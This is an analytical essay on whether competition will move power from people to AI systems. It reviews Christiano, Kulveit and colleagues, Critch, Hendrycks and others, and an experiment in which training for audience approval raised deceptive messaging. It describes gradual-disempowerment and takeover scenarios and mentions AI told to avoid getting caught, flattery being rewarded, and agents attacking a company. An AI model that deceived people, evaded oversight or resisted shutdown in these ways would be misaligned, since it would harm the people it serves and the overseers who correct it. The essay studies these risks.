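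Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they have people to protect. Christiano notes that a misaligned AI could threaten humans with an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems they depend on, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips has no vulnerable people to protect. As a last resort, a friendly AI could put people into storage and revive them when the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this would work, but that most people would hate it and it will almost certainly not be necessary. Machines may be vulnerable too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure that an enemy could attack.

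MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a reckless group with an engineered bioweapon can credibly threaten to kill many people, including its own members, while a group that values those lives cannot. Any technology that makes blackmail easier would therefore tend to shift power towards callous people. They add that a blackmailer might one day create digital minds and threaten to torture them, which would frighten only people who cared about such minds.

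Christiano describes an extreme case in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The other 99% cannot make the same threat, because carrying it out would destroy what they care about. He has no firm view on how serious this problem is. Technology that lets people bind themselves in advance might be a partial remedy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could allow a country to commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack, even if retaliating also hurt the country itself. Such a commitment could make threats believable when they come from a group that cares about what would be destroyed, but the group would have to accept some risk of having to carry them out.

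If agents with good values are a large majority, they may not need to copy their rivals. As Christiano observes, they can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Ruthless agents are therefore most dangerous when they are already powerful or can act before anyone notices.

### Drift, persuasion and haste

Postponing rewards makes sense only for an agent that can keep its values, and keeping them may take resources. Carlsmith suggests that some agents might not care what their successors want, and so would not spend resources checking them. Even a small saving could matter over long periods. An agent that spent 5% of its income on checking would fall behind as quickly as the generous agent in the opening example.

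Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that people might be easier to win over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. Its supporters could then recruit in a way that their opponents could not match. An enemy could also attack an AI that does whatever a particular person wants simply by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by cutting off almost all contact with others, but few would want to live like that.

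The last item on Carlsmith's list is that less reflective agents may have an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. An agent that never asks whether its workers are suffering saves the time and resources needed to find out. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, makes a similar point about people who want to help future generations. They have reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible, because they care about the size of the possible harm, know they cannot foresee all the consequences, and are unsure whether they would endorse their present values after more thought. Someone with short-term aims may have none of these concerns and still change the future a great deal, for instance by reshaping institutions for personal gain.

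In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai also worried that an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes may repeat the user's mistakes, while a misaligned rival can plan freely for the long term. Christiano answered that he meant broad wishes, such as acquiring influence that the user could direct later. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower ones, such as arranging an appointment. Narrow wishes make the AI easier to oversee but less able to compete, while broad ones let it compete but require its user to trust its judgement about nearly everything.

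### Whether competition favours patience, and whose

Christiano expects selection to favour patience mainly because patient investors eventually own more than impatient ones. Hanson likewise predicts in *Long Views Are Competitive* that our descendants will take much longer views, though he does not argue for this in detail. His main claim is that anyone with a long view has to take competition more seriously. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art, fall in love and ignore food and work, but someone who cares about the next decade has to earn a living and maintain relationships, in competition with others doing the same. He complains that most people who say they take a long view simply assume that someone will bring competition under control.

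In a comment on *Long Views Are Competitive*, a reader defends those people. If competition is fierce enough, the world may end up in much the same state whatever anyone does now. Someone who is unsure how fierce it will be should therefore concentrate on the possibility that it is mild, because their efforts could make a difference in that case.

Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason as altruists to plan for the distant future. Tomasik expects far-sighted altruists to remain a minority, because companies and governments also plan strategically, and he doubts that thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. He also suspects that much of today's altruism comes from emotions that do little to help people compete, so selection could remove it and leave only strategic altruism.

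Crawford makes a similar objection with a simple model of how groups grow. People who care about the future and have good values begin as 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, while people who care only about the short term grow at a rate of 1. A group of fanatics begins as 0.2% and grows at a rate of 1.8. The share of people with good values rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics outgrow them. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and considers it implausible that any group of fanatics would keep such an advantage for ever. The model shows only that outgrowing short-sighted rivals is not enough if some far-sighted rivals grow even faster. Fanatics have at times spread very quickly, especially during fear and crisis, but they may also be worse at understanding the world and cooperating with outsiders.

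People who prefer to spend on the present can lose influence even if none of their rivals are fanatics. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on gaining influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI could end up with around 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing those who save.

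### Which disagreements are empirical

Several of these disputes are about facts that nobody yet knows, such as how much speed a civilisation could gain by burning a galaxy, whether settlers could defend a star system with few resources, and how reliably an AI can preserve its values for thousands of years. Physicists and engineers can make progress on the first two by calculation, though they may be unable to predict confidently how wars would go when the technologies used in them do not exist. Researchers can study other questions much sooner. They can test whether simple ideologies persuade people more easily than complicated ones, and economists can compare how fast cautious and reckless organisations grow.

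Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the facts. Christiano says that changing values across generations are the most obvious way the strategy-stealing assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had almost no way to secure them. Someone who shared those wishes would consider this a defeat, but Christiano is not greatly troubled by it, because he thinks that later generations may well be wiser and that he owes them the freedom his ancestors gave him.

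People disagree in a similar way about moral constraints. Carlsmith notes that the assumption comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, in which actions are judged by their results. A strict consequentialist who can win by lying loses nothing by it, provided the lie causes no further harm, but someone who believes lying is wrong in itself would disagree, however much influence the lie gained.

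## Competition that moves decisions from people to AI systems

Carlsmith pictures people living on what their AI systems earn after human labour has lost its value. This depends on banks, courts and governments continuing to respect people's claims. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these institutions could slowly stop doing so, even if AI improves without sudden jumps and no AI system ever seizes power. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. They would count a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe.

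### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states give people a good deal of what they want, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so an institution that makes its people's lives unbearable damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

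In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US output, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee without anyone in the supply chain having to care about them, because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living and the buyer earns money by working too.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Dafoe used this need to explain why states educated their people, and Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, extend the point to political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Culture has also depended on people, because until recently only people could pass on a belief or custom. Harmful beliefs often spread anyway, but a belief that destroyed every community that adopted it would run out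 of followers.

Rentier states offer a partial test, because they live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that people in such states take less part in politics, while the government uses its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners have votes and younger voters expect to grow old. Good institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped to create them, at least where most adults still work. No country has tried to do without its people's labour altogether, so nobody knows how long votes and laws alone would protect people.

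### Why people would hand over the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that displaced workers might have taken. A person using a calculator still decides which sums are worth doing, but AI can increasingly make that decision as well as do the sums. This is a forecast, and people would keep some of their bargaining power if, for example, customers continued to prefer human nurses or teachers.

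Competition can move decisions from people to AI systems even if nobody intends to exclude people. A company that requires a person to approve every AI decision works more slowly and has higher costs than one that does not. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, and few of these have equivalents for AI. People who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, so the replacement comes sooner. This pressure affects everyone who could use AI, including governments that fear falling behind their rivals, whereas earlier models of AI races concerned the companies that build it.

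A law could require human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind but see them mainly as a way to gain time. The more wealth such a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. This pressure depends on how much a human adds to the decision. If a doctor catches errors that an AI system misses, a hospital that keeps its doctors may attract more patients.

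### One industry, followed through all three

Much of the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe arises because losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state add to each other. An imaginary country's insurance industry can show how this happens.

If one insurer lets AI settle claims without asking a person, it can pay within minutes and charge less, so other insurers have to copy it or lose customers. If banks, law firms and shops go through the same change, dismissed staff compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall as a share of the country's income, and few employers still worry about strikes.

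Parliament then debates a law that would require a person to approve every rejection of a claim, but it does not pass. The insurers spend part of their larger profits lobbying against it and advertising automated claims as quick and fair. Many voters already like their cheap policies. They also get their news and advice from AI services whose owners would suffer under similar laws, and some have grown fond of the assistant that handled their claim.

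Income tax now brings in less, while taxes on automated companies bring in more. The government pays generous benefits to people without work. It also automates its tax office, courts and police, partly because a rival state has already done so. The government now hardly needs anything from the citizens who depend on it for their income. If ministers later decide to cut the benefits, they don't have to worry about strikes, lost tax revenue or police siding with protesters. Elections still take place, but AI services shape what voters know, and AI systems draft laws that few people can understand.

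The government intended the benefits as a remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such remedies can shift the burden from one institution to another. People who have lost economic power rely on the state instead, just when it has less reason to serve them. Asking the state to control AI's effect on culture carries a similar risk, because it gives officials more power over what citizens read and hear.

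Some of these links have more support than others. Automation can spread through an industry by ordinary cost-cutting. The lobbying also has precedents, such as the tobacco industry's decades of influence over laws and public attitudes, which Kulveit and colleagues mention. Yet many governments were eventually able to restrict smoking despite opposition from a rich industry, partly because doctors, voters and officials kept their influence while the evidence built up. In the insurance example, people lose influence as the problem grows.

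The cultural link has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later AI models, including some from other companies, which would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. But it did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such imitation, so people have thus far kept control of it.

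The process could end in two ways. People might stay rich but have little say over what the economy produces or what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence in the countries around them. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. A government that still protected people's property and income could prevent this, so the worse case also requires that protection to fail.

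### Obedient systems and disobedient ones

In the insurance example, every AI system does its job. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence even while each system follows its instructions, and conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. Two earlier accounts of a gradual loss of control rest on different assumptions.

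Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what he considers the most important problems if researchers fail to solve alignment. In the first part, he argues that AI greatly increases the number of strategies anyone can try, so it improves measured results much faster than the things those results are supposed to indicate. A campaign, for example, can test many messages to find one that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it has no such test for helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might end up hiding its failures and intimidating people who complained.

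At first people would notice and choose better measures. As the world grew more complicated, they would need AI to find the improvements, which they would judge by another simple measure. Christiano expects no definite moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. The AI systems in this story pursue the targets people gave them, but those targets differ from what people meant. Reliable alignment would therefore remove much of the problem Christiano describes, but leave most of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe in place.

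The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes a position between these two. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that automates the work of managers. Companies that use it grow faster, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that needs no human workers. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators find it hard to show that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the web does not serve their long-term interests, they depend on it too much to shut it down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

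Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that adapt, and it ends the same way each time. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues even if someone drops out and that it matters little who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, aligning or closing one company might achieve little if the others still faced competitive pressure.

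The companies in Critch's production web roughly maximise production, but their true objectives are large, opaque networks of numbers. This makes it unclear whether competition or misalignment causes the harm. A fully automated company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully could trade just as quickly as the others, and people would receive its profits. Competition alone would therefore not explain why the companies in the web ended up working against all their owners.

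It could still explain the loss of oxygen and farmland. Each company's shareholders would gain from its production and bear only a small part of the damage, like the polluting fish farmers in Alexander's story. To avoid this, the shareholders would have to agree on limits, or governments would have to impose them. Critch recommends working on both the systems and the competition between them. In another of his scenarios, two countries each promise to destroy the other if their AI detects an attack, and a false alarm starts a war. People placed between the alarm and the weapons do not prevent the war, because they have orders to retaliate and they receive false information from the faulty system.

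### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the idea of competition to AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

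Hendrycks argues that selection will act on AI systems because they will meet Lewontin's three conditions: companies will use many different systems, developers will base new systems on old ones, and some systems will spread more than others. Selection could also act very quickly on systems that copied and modified themselves, as it could on Bostrom's uploads. If competition had already led companies to let AI design its own successors, people would have little influence over the result.

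Hendrycks supports the premise about selfishness with examples from nature. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would spread more slowly. He calls this "amoral competition" because the lions have no evil intent. He then imagines one company that tells its AI system never to break the law and another that tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Similarly, a company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one tightly connected to its daily operations.

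This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, even without intending to. A washing machine that replaced a laundry worker would be selfish in much the same sense, but nobody would expect it to deceive its owner. Selfishness in this sense can also benefit people. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Google's Chrome browser displaced Internet Explorer by giving users more of what they wanted, since they found the older program slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites.

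### Selection by people

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that when people choose which AI systems to keep, the process resembles domestication and need not favour selfishness. Dogs and cattle meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, just as lions do. But farmers bred from the calmer animals for thousands of years and got rid of many of the dangerous ones, so selection made these animals easier to live with.

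AI development today looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which models to train further, sell or withdraw, and customers choose which to use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety tests, much as a breeder refuses to breed from an aggressive dog.

However, domestication does not guarantee a good result, because breeders can select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that developers reward AI systems for statements that people believe, so a system that flatters its users may do better than one that corrects them. Breeding for one trait can also produce others. Dogs bred for flat faces, for example, struggle to breathe. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to attack an outside company, but they attacked Hugging Face.

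Breeders also compete with one another, and they may want animals that are dangerous to other people, such as guard dogs. A company might likewise prefer an AI system that is loyal to the company and dishonest with its customers. The comparison with domestication would become much weaker if AI systems began copying themselves without permission or choosing which successors to train, because people's preferences would then matter only as far as the systems shared them.

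### An experiment with competing messages

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers select AI messages for their success with an audience. Two small, freely available language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item in the training set, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model then simulated twenty people, each with a different personal description, who said which version they preferred and why.

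One training method taught the model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred. Another, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A separate AI model then checked the new messages for misleading claims and other harms. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful throughout.

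After training with text feedback, Qwen's messages beat those of its untrained version in 50.5% of sales contests, 53.0% of election contests and 57.5% of social media contests. Llama's figures were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. The share of messages with each kind of problem changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
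| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

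The increases sound larger in El and Zou's summary of their results. They report a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 posts per hundred. They also pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 percentage points made 5.7% more misleading claims. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm.

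Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. In three runs, El and Zou's check for misleading claims flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after training on text feedback. People agreed with the AI checker on 88 of 100 sample messages, but for harms this rare, wrongly flagging even one honest message in a hundred would seriously distort the result. Populist language is common and increases consistently, but it need not be false. El and Zou treat it as misalignment while accepting that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

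In El and Zou's experiments, the effect of competition on honesty depended on the simulated audience. When they described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life story, the trained models again won more contests. Populist language rose by an average of 19.3% and misleading sales claims by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

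Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions from Llama, the participants chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't buy anything, so they could not be disappointed by a product, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou note that real users might punish invented claims, which would give a company some reason to prevent them.

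The experiment leaves open whether honesty puts a seller at a disadvantage. Qwen made more misleading sales claims after the simpler kind of training, but its success rate hardly changed. Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. To measure any disadvantage, someone would have to train one model for success alone and another for both success and honesty, then let them compete. If the honest model did almost as well, a law or a cautious company could get rid of the deception without giving up much success.

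The results therefore support the limited claim that developers who reward an AI system only for winning can get more deception without asking for it, even when they tell the system to be truthful. This fits the comparison with a careless breeder better than Hendrycks's picture, because people chose the measure of success and the models did not compete to survive. The result also resembles Christiano's worry about measurable goals. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service refused to train a model on their election material but had no comparable restriction for sales or social media, so companies can block some uses when they want to. The study provides little evidence about whether people would lose control of an economy, because that would involve far more capable systems, many institutions and much longer periods.

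### Whether good advice would be enough

Suppose alignment goes well and everyone has a loyal AI adviser more capable than any human expert. An insurance clerk's adviser could tell her how automation was likely to affect her income and political influence. Millions of people with such advice might act long before they lost control. This possibility is a serious objection to the whole argument, because the advisers would remove the danger that people fail to understand what is happening.

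Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it. People who turn to politics to protect their economic position will face companies whose wealth already gives them political influence. A country that restricts AI also makes itself poorer than its rivals, so the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues include a form of loyal adviser among their possible remedies, AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

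Advice does not solve a collective action problem by itself. The clerk's adviser might tell her that a law on human approval would be good for everyone, but that until Parliament passes one she should buy the cheapest automated policy. The insurer's adviser would tell its directors to automate. Both advisers would be loyal and accurate. They would help more if they could also negotiate with each other, because millions of them might reach an agreement and check that people kept to it with far less effort than people need today. The foragers whom farmers displaced had no such way to bargain. So the objection is strongest if AI improves bargaining at least as quickly as it weakens people's position.

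It also assumes that people would choose truthful advisers. Companies competing for users may offer the advisers that people most enjoy talking to, and El and Zou's experiment gives some reason to doubt that these would always be the most honest. Early benefits could make even honest warnings unpopular. In one of Critch's stories, nearly everyone is delighted when automated organisations build free homes for a large part of humanity and give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise object to the fall in house prices.

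People might instead keep their influence by owning shares in the automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution with great wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich, so the comparison is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they would lose their livelihood. People who own no shares would depend on others from the start.

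People have the most power to protect themselves while companies and governments still need their work. In a simple model presented by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Falling wages would therefore be a late warning, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. If the model is right, workers would be doing well for most of the time when a strike could still work. To use that power, they would have to make sacrifices to prevent a loss that had only been forecast.

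## How much value a future shaped by competition would lose

It makes sense for workers to give something up now to prevent a distant loss only if the loss would be large. The size of that loss depends on which traits competition rewards and on what makes a future valuable, and people disagree about both.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) measures the value of futures on a scale. Extinction with no worthwhile successor is 0, and a future better than all but one in 10,000 of the ways things could go is 1. Gambles define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10% chance of a future worth 1 and a 90% chance of one worth 0.

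### Four possible results

A future shaped by competition could turn out in at least four ways, and each requires different beliefs.

| Result | What must be true about value | What must be true about the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly worthless | Value requires conscious beings with something to enjoy | Minds without experience or enjoyment outcompete the rest |
| Good but far below the best | The best futures are much better than merely pleasant ones | Winners keep valuable traits only as far as these are useful |
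| Worse than nothing | Enough suffering can outweigh everything good | Winners suffer, or gain from the suffering of others |
| Better than people would have chosen | People would have chosen badly | Competition rewards something better than their choice |

The last result can overlap with the others because it compares the competitive future with a chosen one, not with the best one. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5% to 10% of the best, partly because he doubts that people will agree on what is good and act on it. If the best future is worth 1, a chosen one 0.10 and a competitive one 0.04, competition would reduce the future's value by 0.06, not by the full 0.96 between the competitive future and the best.

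Competition could lead to better outcomes than choice in some cases, such as family size. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. On the total view, the world has lost a great deal of value because people chose small families, and selection for larger families could produce a better outcome. Someone who cares more about average wellbeing could conclude the opposite.

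### The argument from past progress

The hopeful view is that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now. Bostrom criticised this view and called it Panglossian, after Pangloss, the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

Bostrom's first objection is that the record may be due to luck, since only planets where intelligence developed have anyone to look back on their history. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only what is compatible with their own existence. Bostrom allows that a much more detailed study of evolution might overcome this bias.

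The objection is weak against recent progress. People already existed in 1800 and could have noticed if nothing had improved since. Since then, life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled, incomes have multiplied, and most adults can now read. States and firms competed throughout, so competition is compatible with enormous gains, and it probably helped produce some of them by rewarding useful inventions.

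His second objection applies to recent progress as well. Even if past improvement was almost inevitable, it may stop when its causes do. Dafoe attributes it to modern states' need for educated and free workers, which would end if the economy no longer needed human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about liberal values. These may have spread because they suited industrial economies, because trade and the fear of war encouraged conformity, or because the countries that happened to industrialise first held them. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further improvement after human work loses its value.

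They also warn that people judge the past by values inherited from it, so history will seem to lead towards their own views. This weakens the evidence for moral progress more than the evidence for progress in health, since parents in every century have wanted their children to live.

The treatment of farm animals is harder to reconcile with optimism. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of tens of billions of animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, though this depends on how much the animals feel and how much their suffering counts. Whether or not they are right, the contrast with people is informative, because many of the groups whose treatment improved could strike, protest and persuade, and chickens cannot. If progress came largely from such pressure, it gives little reason to expect good treatment for future beings who have no bargaining power or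 are designed never to complain.

### When fitness and value are only loosely related

A simple model shows how competition could improve the world and still lose most of what was possible. Imagine scoring a large number of possible societies for fitness, meaning how well they compete, and for value. Both scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. If competition selects a society that is x standard deviations fitter than average, its expected value, in standard deviations above the average, is

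expected value = r × x

About one society in 32,000 is 4 standard deviations fitter than average. If the correlation between fitness and value is 0.3, such a society is expected to be only 1.2 standard deviations better than average. Someone who could select equally strongly for value itself would get a society 4 standard deviations better than average.

The selected society's value could still differ widely from its expected value, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The society has about a one in ten chance of being worse than average, and about a one in 600 chance of being at least 4 standard deviations better than average.

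The shortfall also grows as selection gets stronger. At 1 standard deviation of fitness, the expected value is 0.3, which is 0.7 less than direct selection for value would give. At 4 standard deviations, the shortfall is 2.8. People living through such a process would see steady improvement while falling further behind what they could have had, so the record of progress does not rule out a large loss.

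Nobody has measured the correlation, so the 0.3 is illustrative. A correlation of 0.9 would give an expected value of 3.6, while at −0.3 selection would make things worse. The model also doesn't specify whether an average society is worth having, so a society 1.2 better than average could be very good or still terrible.

A relationship found among ordinary societies might also not hold at the extremes. Carlsmith describes a worry among people who think about the far future that two things which usually go together will stop doing so once something optimises hard for only one. For example, rested employees often work better, so productivity and leisure may rise together among ordinary firms. But a firm that could design its workers would have reason to design ones that never needed rest. If fitness and value diverged in a similar way, the straight line would overestimate the value of the fittest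 societies.

Predictions based on today's societies could also greatly underestimate how much value a highly competitive society would contain. Perhaps the most capable minds are necessarily conscious, and greater intelligence brings richer experience.

### Goods that might survive because they are useful

Asking what a fierce competitor would still need helps show how the loss of value is likely to change as competition intensifies. Carlsmith asks this about a world of locust-like agents, though he admits that "locust" is a biasing label. These agents would have to build spaceships and keep becoming more intelligent, so they would be very different from a mindless substance spreading across the galaxy.

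A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that a superintelligent agent might just release a mindless blight in each new galaxy. Carlsmith replied that the blight might have to fight intelligent rivals or solve problems it had not met before. His answer implies that intelligence is most likely to survive while agents still have rivals, since an agent that had already defeated everyone might get by with much less of it.

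Consciousness is the most important uncertainty, because on most views the other goods matter much less if nobody experiences them. Carlsmith suggests that any mind that can model itself and the world might be conscious. If so, a locust-like world would be full of conscious minds. But he stresses that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether this is true.

He is less hopeful about pleasure, because an agent can pursue a goal without obviously enjoying success, as a chess program does. But pleasure might be closely connected with agents getting what they want, and locust-like agents would still want things. On cooperation, he shares Tomasik's doubt that kindness would extend to the weak.

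Some people hope that beauty will survive competition because efficient things, such as the gazelles that evolution produced, tend to be beautiful. Carlsmith answers that missiles are not very beautiful and that factories are only "okay". A competitive world might at least be varied, with strategies constantly changing as they do in an ecosystem. He counts this variety as a possible advantage over a universe full of identical paper clips or identical happy minds.

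Curiosity seems more secure, because competitors need to know things. But how much of a good survives depends on whether it is wanted for its own sake or only for its usefulness. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who wants books only because being well read is useful to him, and Alice will end up with far more. Like Bob, a competitor would pursue knowledge only as far as that helped it win, which might leave out most of philosophy and history. Carlsmith's comparison is with a demanding job that gives its staff just enough holiday to keep them working.

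So many good things may survive because they are useful, but in much smaller amounts than people would want. Carlsmith compares the result to nature, which some people think has good and bad sides and others find hard to be pleased about. He concludes that a locust-like future might be acceptable but could plausibly be very bad, so people should not simply let it happen.

### The dispute over *The Age of Em*

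Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a competitive future in much more detail. Its "ems" (emulations) are uploads, most copied from fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. They work most of their waking hours, for wages close to the cost of running them. Many exist for only a few hours to do a single task. Hanson nevertheless expects them to love, joke and form friendships, and to find their lives worth living. Comfortable virtual surroundings cost little, and people who are very good at their work often enjoy it.

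The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argued that the ems would be slaves, because their makers would select for docility. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it likes its life and wants to do its work. But selecting strongly for docility might reduce output, because many of the most productive people today are ambitious and hard to manage. Competition between owners could then favour freer ems.

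Alexander, who reviewed the book, accepted that a world of happy workaholics is hard to criticise if only happiness counts, and that people from earlier centuries might find the present as horrifying as he found the ems. He still wanted to defend his own values, however provincial. He also doubted that ems would stay so human, because competition would reward anyone who learned to edit out the parts of a mind that did not help it work. If he was right, Hanson's world would be a stage on the way to the emptier futures that Bostrom describes.

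Part of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a million ems each live for one pleasant afternoon, and each life contains 1 unit of wellbeing. On the total view, this is a gain of a million units. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. With a threshold of 2, the same million lives would count as a loss of a million units.

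### Futures worse than nothing

If useful minds are conscious, consciousness is more likely to survive competition, and the future is less likely to be worthless. But those minds may also be able to suffer, which could make the future worse than worthless. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and a digital worker might learn from something similar. A careful designer could look for a less unpleasant signal that worked as well, but a competitor who did not care about suffering would have no reason to do so.

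Tomasik, who prioritizes preventing suffering, fears that spreading into space could multiply it enormously. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, run detailed simulations containing sentient creatures, or use software whose simple parts could suffer. This could happen without cruelty if the suffering were a by-product of something useful and the victims had no power to object.

The amount of suffering that would make such a future worse than nothing depends on how heavily suffering counts relative to happiness. Assume that a given quantity of resources can produce either happiness or suffering of equal intensity, and that all resources go to one or the other.

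| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | Share of resources at which the two cancel out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | about 9% |
| 100 | about 1% |

Allowing for uncertainty about morality, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count roughly 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create harm. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than that has more reason to fear even a mostly happy competitive world.

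### Why a pleasant future could be far from the best

A future with little suffering could still lose most of the available value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people, all free and wonderfully happy. War is over, nature has recovered, and almost no animals or digital beings suffer. They argue that on most plausible moral views this world is not nearly ideal, though most people would think it is.

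Their explanation is that value may behave like a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the number of lives. When factors multiply, success in one cannot make up for failure in another. A world that reaches 80% of the ideal on each of ten factors is worth

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

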